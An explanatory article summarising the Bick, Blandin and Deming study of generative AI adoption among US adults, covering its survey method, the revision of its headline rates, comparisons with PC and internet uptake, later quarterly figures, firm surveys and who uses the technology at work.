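# Findings of "The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI" by Bick, Blandin and Deming

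## How the August 2024 survey was done and what it found overall

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* is a working paper by the economists Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard University. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates economists' papers before peer review, issued it in September 2024. The paper estimates how many working-age Americans use generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Bick, Blandin and Deming originally estimated that 39.4 percent of people aged 18 to 64 used it in August 2024, and that 28.0 percent of workers used it for their jobs. They have since raised these figures to 44.6 and 33.3 percent, after an experiment on the wording of their questionnaire.

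Before the August 2024 survey, nobody had asked a national sample of Americans whether they used any generative AI, at work or at home, and how often. A Census Bureau survey had counted firms, 5.4 percent of which reported using AI in February 2024, and the Pew Research Center had asked adults only about ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Several experiments had measured how much faster people worked with such tools. By March 2024, hundreds of millions of people were using the most common tools each month, according to a blog summary of the paper, the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024).

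### The sample and its weights

Bick, Blandin and Deming added their questions to the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020 to give quick estimates of the labour market during the pandemic. The RPS copies, often word for word, the demographic and employment questions of the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly labour force survey that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This lets them benchmark the RPS against the CPS, which in August 2024 covered about 58,000 people in the same age range, more than ten times as many as the RPS.

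Respondents came from Qualtrics, a commercial survey company with a panel of about 15 million people who have signed up online to answer questionnaires for pay. Bick and colleagues paid Qualtrics $6.90 per completed survey, of which the respondent received 30 to 50 percent. The median respondent took ten and a half minutes. Because people choose to join, the panel is not a random sample of the population. But Qualtrics can aim its invitations at particular groups, and Bick and colleagues set targets for gender, age, race and ethnicity, education, marital status, number of children, household income and region.

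The August survey received 5,014 responses, collected in the same weeks as the CPS. Bick, Blandin and Deming dropped 33 people in military jobs, 9 who gave contradictory answers about being employed, 112 whose occupation could not be coded, and 157 workers with no information on their use of generative AI at work in the previous week, almost all of whom had been away from their jobs. These exclusions account for 311 of the 332 responses dropped. The analysis uses the remaining 4,682 people, 3,216 of them employed.

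The targeting worked only roughly. People aged 18 to 24 made up 8.1 percent of the RPS sample, against 14.9 percent in the CPS. People with no more than a high school education were also underrepresented (32.4 against 37.5 percent), while households with incomes of $50,000 or less (32.7 against 25.8 percent) and the unemployed (8.7 against 3.4 percent) were overrepresented. Bick, Blandin and Deming corrected for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits.

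A simplified example that weights by age alone shows what weighting does. To restore the right age mix, each respondent aged 18 to 24 has to count as 14.9 / 8.1 = 1.84 people, and each older respondent as 85.1 / 91.9 = 0.93. Suppose that 50 percent of the young and 38 percent of everyone else use generative AI (these rates are invented). The estimate would then be 0.081 × 50 + 0.919 × 38 = 39.0 percent without weights and 0.149 × 50 + 0.851 × 38 = 39.8 percent with them. The difference equals the 6.8-point shortfall in the young people's share multiplied by the 12-point gap in use. So even a sample with barely half the young people it should have can be less than a point off overall, provided the young people in it resemble the missing ones.

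Bick and colleagues weighted the sample to match the CPS on many traits, using a method called raking. The computer adjusts the weights until the sample matches on one trait, then moves on to the next, which slightly upsets the match on the first. It keeps cycling through the traits until the sample matches on all of them. They matched 48 statistics, including employment status, education by gender, and occupation, with 295 categories in total. They included occupation because managers were clearly over-represented in the raw data.

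### The questions

The questions on generative AI opened with the definition given above and three examples: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the image generator Midjourney. Respondents then said whether they had heard of generative AI before the survey, and those who had not skipped the remaining questions about it. Employed respondents who had heard of it answered the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Later, everyone who had heard of it, employed or not, answered a similar question about use outside work. The authors modeled these questions on the ones the CPS had asked about personal computers since 1984.

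The survey first asked whether respondents had heard of generative AI and counted those who had not as non-users. This group made up 25.5 percent of respondents in the paper's February 2025 revision, which pools the August survey with another from November 2024. Some of them may well have used generative AI without knowing the term, for example through a writing assistant in their email program. The later revision of the headline figure depends on the opening question.

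The wording "Do you use" also has no time limit, so somebody who opened ChatGPT twice in the spring could honestly answer yes or no. The adoption rate, the share who answer yes, therefore combines daily users with occasional ones. The follow-up questions are more precise because respondents had to say on how many days they had used the technology in the previous week.

### The headline rates

| August 2024, original paper (percent) | Any use | At least one day last week | Every day last week |
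|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, all adults 18–64 | 39.4 | 32.0 | 10.9 |
| For work, employed only | 28.0 | 24.2 | 10.6 |
| Outside work, all adults 18–64 | 32.7 | 25.9 | 6.4 |

More people used generative AI outside work than for work, but those who used it for work used it more regularly. Of those who used it for their jobs, 38 percent did so every workday, while 20 percent of those who used it outside work did so every day.

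In the August 2024 survey, 28 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their job, and 24 percent had used it for work on at least one day in the previous week. People cite both figures as the share of workers using generative AI on the job, and the paper's abstract uses the 24 percent figure. Nearly 4 percent of workers said they used it for their job but had not done so that week.

The rows also have different denominators, so they cannot be added. About 74 percent of people aged 18 to 64 were employed, so the 28.0 percent of workers who used generative AI for work were roughly 21 percent of all adults in that age range. Subtracting the outside-work rate from the overall rate leaves 6.7 percent of adults who used it only for work. About 14 percent therefore used it both at work and outside it, and nearly 19 percent used it only outside work.

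The paper's main figure, used for the table here, is the best source for the daily rates, because the results text of the original paper swaps two of them. The text gives 10.6 percent overall and 10.9 percent at work, while the figure gives 10.9 percent overall and 10.6 percent at work. Only the figure's version adds up. At work, 10.6 percent daily, 13.6 percent on some days and 3.9 percent not in the last week come to 28.1 percent, within rounding of the total. The paper's introduction and the St. Louis Fed summary also give 10.6 percent for daily use at work.

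### Sampling error and the online panel

If the 4,682 respondents were a simple random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error on the overall rate would be

1.96 × √(0.394 × 0.606 / 4,682) = 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points either way. For the work rate, with its smaller sample, it would be about 1.6 points, and for single occupations or age groups a good deal more.

The true uncertainty is larger. Unequal weights make an estimate more variable because it depends more heavily on some people's answers. If the weights doubled the variance, for instance, the margin on the overall rate would grow to 2.0 points. The formula is also meant for a random sample of the whole population, which this survey did not use. Increasing the sample size does not reduce errors caused by who joins the panel.

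A pilot survey in June 2024, with 2,551 responses, found similar rates: 38.0 percent overall, 25.6 percent for work and 33.3 percent outside work. Bick, Blandin and Deming could not distinguish the rise in work use between June and August from chance. The similar results suggest that the method gives stable answers, but both surveys drew on the same panel, so any bias in it would have affected both.

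The main worry about the survey is that people who sign up to answer online questionnaires for a few dollars may well be more comfortable with technology than other people. Weighting cannot correct this, because it adjusts only for traits that both surveys record. If the nurses on the panel are keener on new software than other nurses, the national figure will reflect that keenness even when nurses are given their proper weight. In *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, a set of slides for a talk, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) describe the panel as "opt-in" and name selection on unobserved traits as the key potential concern.

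The original paper's checks show small signs that the sample tilted toward people in computing and information fields. Among college graduates, computers, mathematics and statistics was the most over-represented subject relative to a large Census Bureau survey, and weighting barely improved the match on college subjects. Information services also stood out as over-represented among industries before weighting.

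One reply is that the RPS agrees with government surveys on measures it was not adjusted to match. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) grants that selection on unobserved traits remains possible, but points to close matches on hours worked, earnings, job tenure and working from home. The match on working from home is some evidence against such selection, since one would expect a panel of unusually digital people to differ from the government figures there, but it is still indirect evidence about AI.

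Bick, Blandin and Deming responded more directly in December 2024 by placing their questions in a second survey, the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA), which uses a different online provider and covers ages 20 to 64. In the February 2025 revision, they report that 40.7 percent of its 4,698 respondents used generative AI, compared with 39.6 percent in the pooled RPS surveys. The rates for use at work were 27.1 and 26.5 percent, respectively. These similar results make it unlikely that the finding is specific to Qualtrics. Since the SWAA is also an online survey, it does little to address the concern that online respondents in general differ from other people.

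Bick, Blandin and Deming compared their results with a survey by Pew, which draws its sample from postal addresses and includes people without internet access. In February 2024, Pew found that 27 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT. The comparable share in the pooled RPS surveys was 29 percent. This is the best of the outside checks, but the surveys differed in question and timing. Asking about ever having used ChatGPT should raise Pew's figure relative to asking about current use, while asking at least six months earlier should lower it. Pew's question also covered only one product, so it supports the overall rate of 39.4 percent only indirectly.

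### The revision to 44.6 percent

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* went through four working-paper revisions in 2025 before *Management Science* published it in 2026. The February 2025 abstract still gave the figure as "nearly 40 percent". By October 2025 the abstract gave 45 percent for late 2024, and the journal version kept that number. Both figures come from the same respondents, weighted differently.

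| Version | Survey | Overall | For work | Outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, September 2024 | June 2024 pilot | 38.0 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Original, September 2024 | August 2024 | 39.4 | 28.0 | 32.7 |
| Revision, February 2025 | August and November 2024 | 39.6 | 26.5 | 33.7 |
| Journal version, 2026 | June 2024 pilot | 43.9 | 32.9 | 36.9 |
| Journal version, 2026 | August 2024 | 44.6 | 33.3 | 36.0 |
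| Journal version, 2026 | November 2024 | 46.3 | 31.0 | 39.3 |

Bick, Blandin and Deming explain why in the online appendix to the journal version. In August 2025 they ran a randomised experiment inside their survey. They gave one group the original sequence, which first asked whether people had heard of generative AI. They asked the other group directly about use, and asked only those who said no for a reason, with "not heard of it" among the options. The share who had heard of generative AI was 79.6 percent in the first group and 88.4 percent in the second. Among those who had heard of it, the share of users was about the same in both groups, so the original opening question had been screening out users as well as non-users. The researchers suspect that some respondents said they had not heard of generative AI because they guessed this would spare them further questions.

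They then increased the weight of users in the first group until its rates matched those of the second, and applied the same adjustment to the 2024 surveys, in which everyone had received the original sequence. As a rough check, if use rises in proportion to awareness, 39.4 percent becomes 39.4 × 88.4 / 79.6 = 43.8 percent, a little under the published 44.6. The work rate rose more than proportionally, from 28.0 to 33.3 percent. This was possible because they made the adjustment separately for work and home use and by employment status.

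The correction assumes that the opening question distorted the results as much in August 2024 as it did a year later. The paper's evidence is that the share of people claiming to have heard of generative AI hardly moved, from 79.4 percent in August 2024 to 79.6 percent in August 2025. This is a little odd, given how much use grew in between. It fits the suspicion that many of the people who said no were avoiding further questions, since real ignorance ought to have fallen over the year. But if real ignorance did fall, then more of the people who said no in 2024 were telling the truth, and a correction measured in 2025 is somewhat too large for 2024. The experiment leaves little doubt about the direction of the correction, but its exact size for 2024 is an extrapolation from the 2025 results.

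Bick, Blandin and Deming now use the higher figure, 44.6 percent, as their estimate for August 2024. The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) reports a rate of 54.6 percent, up 10 points in 12 months, which is a rise from 44.6 percent rather than the original 39.4. By August 2026 the rate had reached 60.8 percent, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The 5.2-point difference between the two August 2024 figures, which came from the order of two questions, is almost four times the textbook margin of error.

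The SWAA took its questions from the same module as the RPS, so its agreement with the unadjusted RPS could not have revealed a fault in those questions, and its 40.7 percent is not evidence against the revised rate. Bick and colleagues show in the appendix that, after the adjustment, the share using ChatGPT in the pooled 2024 surveys is 32.3 percent. That is five points above Pew's 27 percent, compared with two points before the adjustment. Growth could explain the gap, since overall use rose by about 10 points in the following year and Pew's survey was six to nine months older. Still, the Pew comparison is weaker support than it was when the two figures nearly matched, and Pew's broader "ever used" question makes the gap harder to explain.

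By contrast, a survey closer in time fits better with a rate in the mid-forties than with one just under 40. In November 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,370 US adults about large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Its report, *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public*, estimates that 47 percent had used one and 40 percent had used ChatGPT. The first number is close to the revised RPS rate of 46.3 percent for the same month. The match is partly luck, because the 47 percent includes anyone who had ever used the technology and the sample was not capped at age 64.

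## How adoption compared with the PC and the internet, and how it has grown since

Bick and colleagues modelled their questions on older ones from the Current Population Survey so that they could compare generative AI with the PC and the internet. They concluded in September 2024 that Americans had adopted generative AI faster than either.

Bick, Blandin and Deming date each technology from its first mass-market product. For the PC, this is the IBM PC of August 1981, the first computer to sell more than a million units. For the internet, it is April 1995, when the National Science Foundation closed its research network, NSFNet, and let the internet carry commercial traffic. For generative AI, it is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They compare the share of people using each technology the same number of years after these dates, or as close to that as the old surveys allow.

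The rates for computers come from an occasional supplement to the CPS that began in October 1984. Interviewers asked people whether they directly used a computer for their job and whether they did at home. The supplement did not cover the internet until 2001, so for the 1990s Bick and colleagues rely on the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that estimates internet use from the subscriber numbers of regulators and service providers. The ITU's figures include people of all ages, not just those aged 18 to 64, but they agree closely with the CPS in the years both cover.

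| Percent using | Years on the clock | Overall | For work (employed only) | Outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, August 2024, original paper | 2 | 39.4 | 28.0 | 32.7 |
| Generative AI, August 2024, journal version | 2 | 44.6 | 33.3 | 36.0 |
| Computers, 1984 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Internet, 1997 | 2 | 20 | no data | no data |

Computer use then climbed slowly, to nearly 70 percent in year 22. Internet use reached 60 percent in about year seven and rose to 90 percent over the next two decades.

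### At work and outside it

In the original paper, generative AI was only slightly ahead of computers in use at work, at 28 percent compared with 25 percent, though it got there a year sooner. The gap was much larger outside work, where the February 2025 revision put use at 34 percent for generative AI and 5 percent for computers. The revised figures for use at work were 27 and 25 percent.

In 1984, 20 percent of adults used a computer, but only 5 percent used one at home. So about 15 percent of adults, or three quarters of computer users, must have used one only at work. Among generative AI users in August 2024, about one in six used it only at work.

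In the abstract of the February 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues wrote that generative AI had been adopted at work as fast as the PC. In the journal version, they call work adoption faster than the PC's, with an even wider lead in overall adoption. The 1984 figures had not changed, but the correction for question order had raised the 2024 work rates.

Counting in whole calendar years also hides some of generative AI's lead. The 25 percent figure for computer use at work dates from October 1984, 38 months after the IBM PC went on sale, while the August 2024 figure for generative AI dates from only 21 months after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT reached 38 months in January 2026, between two quarterly surveys that put generative AI use at work at 40.7 and 43.4 percent, both well above the figure for computers. Harvard University's tracker now reports that generative AI reached about 44 percent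 of workers in a third of the time that PCs took.

### Testing the comparison

The choice of start date is debatable. Three popular computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would put the 1984 figures in year seven and make PC adoption look even slower. In a footnote to the February 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues say they chose the dates partly from ChatGPT's answers about when each technology's first mass-market product appeared. This is an odd way to pick a baseline, but the overall result does not depend on it. If use rose in a straight line between the published points, the internet took more than four years to reach 39 percent and the PC about ten. Generative AI would lose its lead over the internet only if its start date were moved back to around the middle of 2020, when it had no mass-market product.

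Cost is a more serious problem for the comparison. A PC in the early 1980s was an expensive machine that mostly stayed on one desk, and using the internet in 1997 required a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT is free to try and takes no technical skill. Bick and colleagues point out that similar adoption rates at work therefore do not imply similar benefits. An employer who paid for a computer in 1984 presumably expected it to help a good deal, while a worker will use a free website even if it helps only a little.

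Generative AI also ran on equipment that people already owned. In 2022, 96.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, according to a Census Bureau survey that Bick and colleagues cite. So generative AI spread quickly partly because computers, phones and the internet had already spread. This doesn't make the adoption rates less accurate, but it makes them weaker evidence of how much people valued the new technology than the same rates would have been for the PC.

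The surveys also differ in what they count as use. The 1984 question was about "a computer", so a clerk at a terminal connected to the company mainframe could say yes, even though such terminals had nothing to do with the IBM PC. This should raise the computer rate at work and shrink generative AI's lead. Outside work, the wording favours generative AI. The CPS asked about use at home, which excludes a student in a college computer room, while the RPS asked about any use outside the job, which includes looking up a recipe on a phone in a shop. Even so, counting such students could not plausibly bring the 5 percent rate close to 34 percent.

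The adoption rates also don't measure how much people used each technology. Someone with a computer on their desk in 1984 may well have worked at it for hours, while only 10.6 percent of workers used generative AI every workday in August 2024. The comparison is good evidence that generative AI reached people sooner, but much weaker evidence that it mattered as much to their work.

### The quarterly surveys since August 2024

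Bick, Blandin and Deming have repeated the survey every quarter. They publish the overall rates as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and separate series as *Adoption Rate for Work* and *Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. All the figures below are on the revised basis, and those for August 2026 come from Harvard University's tracker.

| Survey quarter | Overall | For work (employed only) | Outside work |
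|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 (August) | 44.6 | 33.3 | 36.0 |
| Q4 2024 (November) | 46.3 | 31.0 | 39.3 |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0 | 32.7 | 41.9 |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9 | 35.1 | 45.9 |
| Q3 2025 (August) | 54.5 | 37.4 | 48.6 |
| Q4 2025 (November) | 55.9 | 40.7 | 49.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9 | 43.4 | 51.3 |
| Q2 2026 (May) | 61.8 | 45.2 | 54.8 |
| Q3 2026 (August) | 60.8 | 40.5 | – |

From August 2024 to May 2026, the overall adoption rate rose by 17.2 points from a starting rate of 44.6 percent. Using the original starting figure of 39.4 percent would overstate the rise as 22.4 points. The overstatement is proportionally larger for work adoption, which rose by 11.9 points but would appear to have risen by 17.2 if measured from the original 28.0 percent.

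The upward trend broke between May and August 2026, when overall use fell by one percentage point, which is within sampling error, and use at work fell by 4.7 points. With about 3,500 workers in each survey, roughly the number in 2024, the textbook margin of error on a change between two surveys is 2.3 points, or 3.3 if weighting doubles the variance. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in use at work. But the May figures come from tables last updated on 4 August 2026, before the newest results, so a revision to the earlier quarters could account for some of the drop.

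Other surveys show different trends. Gallup found that 52 percent of workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* gives 53 percent for August. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that a survey by Hartley and colleagues showed use at work declining while Gallup's figures and the RPS were rising. One quarter's fall in the RPS is too little evidence to establish a trend.

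People who use AI may be using it more often. In polls by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, the share of US adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*).

Gallup's numbers also provide a check on the RPS, because Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and so avoids the main weakness of the RPS, its opt-in panel. Gallup's 53 percent counts anyone who uses AI at work a few times a year or more, and the question is not limited to generative AI, so one would expect it to exceed the 40.5 percent in the RPS. The figures for regular use are closer. Gallup found that 32 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a week in August 2026, and in the RPS of November 2025, 35.2 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous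 week. These comparisons don't suggest that the RPS greatly overstates use at work.

### Why counts of firms are lower

In February 2024 the Census Bureau found that 5.4 percent of firms used AI. Six months later, 28.0 percent of workers told Bick, Blandin and Deming that they used generative AI for their jobs. The researchers inferred that people were using it in firms that had not officially adopted it. The tools are cheap and aimed at consumers, so workers can start using them without approval.

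Some of the paper's own data don't fit well with this. In August 2024, 27 percent of workers said their employer encouraged them to use generative AI. Of these, 82.9 percent used it, compared with 7.1 percent of the rest. Users with encouragement therefore made up 22.4 percent of the workforce (0.27 × 82.9), and users without it 5.2 percent (0.73 × 7.1). This means about four in five users said their employer encouraged them. An employer can encourage AI use without the firm adopting AI, but secret use cannot account for most of the adoption.

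The Census Bureau's estimate of business AI use depends a good deal on how it words the question. Until November 2025, it asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", which was meant to leave out simple tasks like drafting emails. It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". The share of businesses reporting AI use had reached just under 10 percent in September 2025 under the old wording. Under the new wording, it was about 18 percent at the end of the year, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys.

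Firm size also matters because the Census Bureau's headline rate gives every firm equal weight. Allen shows that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of all firms but employ only 26.6 percent of workers, while the 0.9 percent of firms with 250 or more employees account for 56.2 percent. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that weighting firms by number of employees raises the headline rate from 18 percent to 32 percent.

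| What the figure counts | Date | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | February 2024 | 5.4 |
| Firms using AI in any business function | End of 2025 | 18 |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32 |
| Workers using generative AI for their job (RPS) | November 2025 | 41 |
| Workers at firms using large language models (Atlanta Fed) | November 2025 | 54 |
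| Workers at firms using any AI (Atlanta Fed) | November 2025 | 78 |

Weighting closes 14 points of the 23-point gap between the Census Bureau's 18 percent and the RPS's 41 percent. The remaining gap is still puzzling because the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI should be higher than the share who use it themselves, since hardly any firm has every employee using it, but here it is lower. Part of the explanation may be that the person who fills in the form does not know whether colleagues use AI. In late 2025, 10 to 11 percent of the Census Bureau's respondents answered "do not know". Allen suggests that other respondents may still take the question to mean substantial use.

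The last two rows come from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of 1,032 executives. Allen thinks the surveys differ mainly because they count different units and cover different mixes of firm sizes. This explains the RPS figure fairly well but the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent poorly, because weighting by employment raises the Census Bureau's figure only from 18 to 32 percent. The rest of the gap must come from how each survey asks the question and who answers. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning, and Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report using AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) find a similarly high rate, 69 percent of firms, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

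The gap between people's own use of AI and their employers' nearly disappears when the same people report both. In August 2026, 53 percent of Gallup's respondents said they used AI themselves, and 49 percent said their organisation had integrated it. The figure for organisations was 41 percent in Gallup's February survey of 23,717 employees.

The Census Bureau's own rate has also risen, from 19.8 percent in early May 2026, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the consultancy Kent Applied reports the bureau's data. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product in September 2026, but its data come from the payments company Ramp,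 whose customers are not a random sample of firms.

Comparisons with the Census Bureau's next results will need care, because since 19 October 2026 the bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The change followed an executive order. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) asks whether the new wording will alter the answers.

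## Who used generative AI at work

In August 2024, men were more likely than women to use generative AI at work, and workers under 50 were more likely to use it than older workers. Graduates were about twice as likely to use it as non-graduates. The rates here come from the original paper unless labelled otherwise. A later correction for question order raised the overall rates, but Bick and colleagues report that it did not change any of the qualitative patterns.

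### Gender, age and education

| August 2024, original paper (percent) | For work (employed only) | Outside work (all adults 18–64) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| Women | 23.3 | 29.4 |
| Age 18–29 | 34.5 | 41.3 |
| Age 30–39 | 34.6 | 35.0 |
| Age 40–49 | 29.5 | 32.9 |
| Age 50–64 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| No bachelor's degree | 19.6 | 26.8 |
| Bachelor's degree | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| Graduate degree | 40.9 | 43.0 |
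| Graduates: science, technology, engineering, mathematics (STEM) | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Graduates: business, communication, economics | 40.0 | 47.0 |
| Graduates: liberal arts and all other subjects | 22.4 | 28.4 |

The gender and education gaps in generative AI use were smaller outside work than at work. The share of men using it was 6.7 percentage points higher than the share of women outside work, and 8.9 points higher at work. People with a bachelor's degree were 1.6 times as likely as people without one to use it outside work, and twice as likely to use it for their jobs. Differences by age were almost the same in both settings, except that people under 30 differed noticeably from people in their thirties only outside work.

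Workers with a graduate degree were about as likely to use generative AI at work as those with only a bachelor's degree, but they were more likely to use it every workday. Of workers with a graduate degree, 18.7 percent used it every workday, compared with 14.5 percent of those with only a bachelor's degree and 6.8 percent of those with neither.

The rates by college major don't fit well with the rest of the table. Every graduate belongs to one of the three groups of majors, so the three work rates should average about 40 percent, the rate for all graduates. That happens only if STEM graduates outnumber the "liberal arts and other" group by nearly three to one, which is implausible because the latter includes education, psychology and most of the social sciences. Bick and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. The order of the three groups may well be right, since the June pilot had the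 same one, but the exact rates may be inaccurate.

### Occupation and industry

Bick and colleagues sorted jobs into twelve groups. "Personal services" covers healthcare support, protective services, food service, cleaning and personal care. "Blue collar" covers construction, repair, production and transport.

| Original paper (percent) | For work, June 2024 pilot | For work, August 2024 | Outside work, August 2024 |
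|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 55.3 | 49.6 | 42.0 |
| Management | 36.9 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| Business and finance | 37.5 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
| Education | 36.4 | 38.4 | 39.6 |
| Arts, entertainment and sports | 51.0 | 30.6 | 44.1 |
| Architecture, engineering and science | 34.3 | 29.1 | 38.8 |
| Health practitioners | 29.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 |
| Sales | 15.6 | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| Blue collar | 20.3 | 22.1 | 31.6 |
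| Legal and social services | 28.9 | 20.0 | 33.7 |
| Office and administration | 16.7 | 19.7 | 31.9 |
| Personal services | 13.1 | 12.5 | 27.2 |

Managers and computing workers used generative AI at work at the same rate in August, but more managers used it every workday (22.3 percent, against 17.3 percent in computing). In their summary for the St. Louis Fed, Bick and colleagues suggest that the most important finding may be how widespread use was across all groups. The most surprising evidence for this is that the blue-collar rate was slightly higher than the rate for office and administrative staff, who work with text and forms all day. However, the paper's conclusion rounds the blue-collar rate up to "nearly one in four", and only 16.2 percent of blue-collar workers had used generative AI for work in the week before the survey.

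More office staff used generative AI outside work (31.9 percent) than for work (19.7 percent). This suggests that something about their jobs limited their use at work more than unfamiliarity with the tools did.

By industry, the share of workers who used generative AI at work ranged from 15.2 percent in leisure, accommodation and other services to 51.2 percent in a group that combines finance, real estate and information. The paper's text calls this group "Finance, Insurance, and Real Estate", which leaves out information. When Bick and colleagues split the group in the February 2025 revision, information had the highest rate of any industry, at 58 percent. Agriculture and extraction ranked second in August, at 35.7 percent, ahead of professional and business services. This ranking is probably due to chance, because the industry is small and had few respondents.

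The February 2025 revision also compares generative AI use across twelve occupation groups with earlier estimates of its usefulness. Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors had judged, for each work task, whether large language models could greatly increase productivity. An occupation's exposure score is the share of its tasks for which they answered yes. Exposure scores and actual use had a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Managers used generative AI more than their score predicted, while office staff and legal and social service workers used it less. Bick and colleagues suggest that the scores may be wrong for some tasks, or that costs and regulation kept some workers from adopting it. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only twelve groups, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.90.

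### What the regression adds

These groups overlap. Managers, for example, are more likely than cleaners to have a degree, so a gap between occupations may reflect a gap in education. To separate these effects, Bick and colleagues ran a regression on the August data to estimate how much each trait adds to the chance of using generative AI at work when the other traits stay the same. The baseline is a man in his thirties without a bachelor's degree who works in personal services, whose estimated chance is 20.7 percent. A bachelor's degree adds 16.2 percentage points and a management job adds 27.2, which brings a male manager of the same age with a degree to 64.2 percent. Being a woman subtracts 8.5 points, which puts a female manager of the same age and education at 55.7 percent.

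The gap between men and women was 8.9 points before adjusting for age, education and broad occupation, and 8.5 points after, so those differences explain almost none of it. The margin of error on the adjusted gap is about 3.6 points either way. But the twelve occupation groups are broad, and men and women within "management" or "health practitioners" often do different jobs. The regression also leaves out college major, industry and the employer's attitude, any of which could account for part of the gap.

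The lead of architects, engineers and scientists over personal service workers shrank more, from 16.6 points in the raw figures to 5.9 in the regression, which is within the margin of error. Most of the raw lead therefore reflected who worked in those jobs, chiefly people with degrees. The age gap did not shrink. Workers over 50 trailed those in their thirties by 17.9 points in the raw data and 18.8 in the regression.

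The regression explains little of the variation between individuals, with an adjusted R-squared of 0.13. On average, it gives users about a 37 percent chance of being users and non-users about 24 percent, compared with 28 percent for everyone if the model had no information. The gaps between groups are real, but a person's gender, age, education and line of work are a poor guide to whether that person uses generative AI. Narrower job categories help only a little, since detailed occupation explained less than 18 percent of the variation in the 2025 and 2026 surveys.

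The model also adds a fixed amount for each characteristic, which can produce impossible probabilities at the extremes. For a woman over 50 who has no degree and works in personal services, it gives a minus 6.5 percent chance of using generative AI at work. The estimates are useful as average gaps between groups, but less useful as forecasts for particular kinds of people.

### The same groups as in 1984, except by gender

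The 1984 survey also shows which workers were the first to use computers.

| Percent using at work | Generative AI, August and November 2024 (February 2025 revision) | Computers, October 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| No bachelor's degree | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| Bachelor's degree | 36.2 | 42.5 |
| Graduate degree | 41.1 | 42.3 |
| Age 18–29 | 28.7 | 24.8 |
| Age 30–39 | 31.0 | 29.5 |
| Age 40–49 | 30.5 | 24.6 |
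| Age 50–64 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Men | 29.1 | 21.6 |
| Women | 23.5 | 29.6 |

Early computer use and generative AI use follow nearly the same pattern by education and similar patterns by age, but they differ by gender. Bick and colleagues attribute this difference to office jobs. Secretaries and other administrative staff, most of them women, took up computers early, possibly because word processors were replacing typewriters. Nearly half of office and administrative workers used a computer in 1984, while fewer than one in five used generative AI for work in August 2024.

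This is a good explanation of why women were ahead in 1984, but not of why men were ahead in 2024, because almost all of the 2024 gap remained when the regression compared men and women in the same broad occupation.

Computer use in 1984 was also more concentrated in certain occupations than generative AI use was in 2024. It exceeded 90 percent in computing jobs and was below 10 percent in most blue-collar and personal service jobs. Still, the ranking of occupations was similar. Across twelve broad occupation groups, the correlation between computer use in 1984 and generative AI use in 2024 was 0.66, nearly the same as the 0.67 for the exposure scores, which were designed to predict generative AI use.

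Use of both technologies rose with earnings up to about the 80th percentile and then dipped slightly. Part of the dip may come from the method used to smooth the curves, which tends to pull them down at the edges of the data. With occupation, industry, education and other traits held constant, users of either technology earned about 23 percent more per week than non-users. For generative AI, the premium was 40 percent for workers who used it every workday, while users who had not used it in the past week earned no more than non-users.

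Bick and colleagues give three possible explanations for the wage premium among workers who use generative AI, but say they cannot distinguish between them with their data. The tasks that suit generative AI may already pay better, more productive workers may adopt new tools sooner, or generative AI may raise productivity and therefore wages. The first two seem likely to account for much of the premium, because 40 percent is a large difference less than two years after ChatGPT's release.

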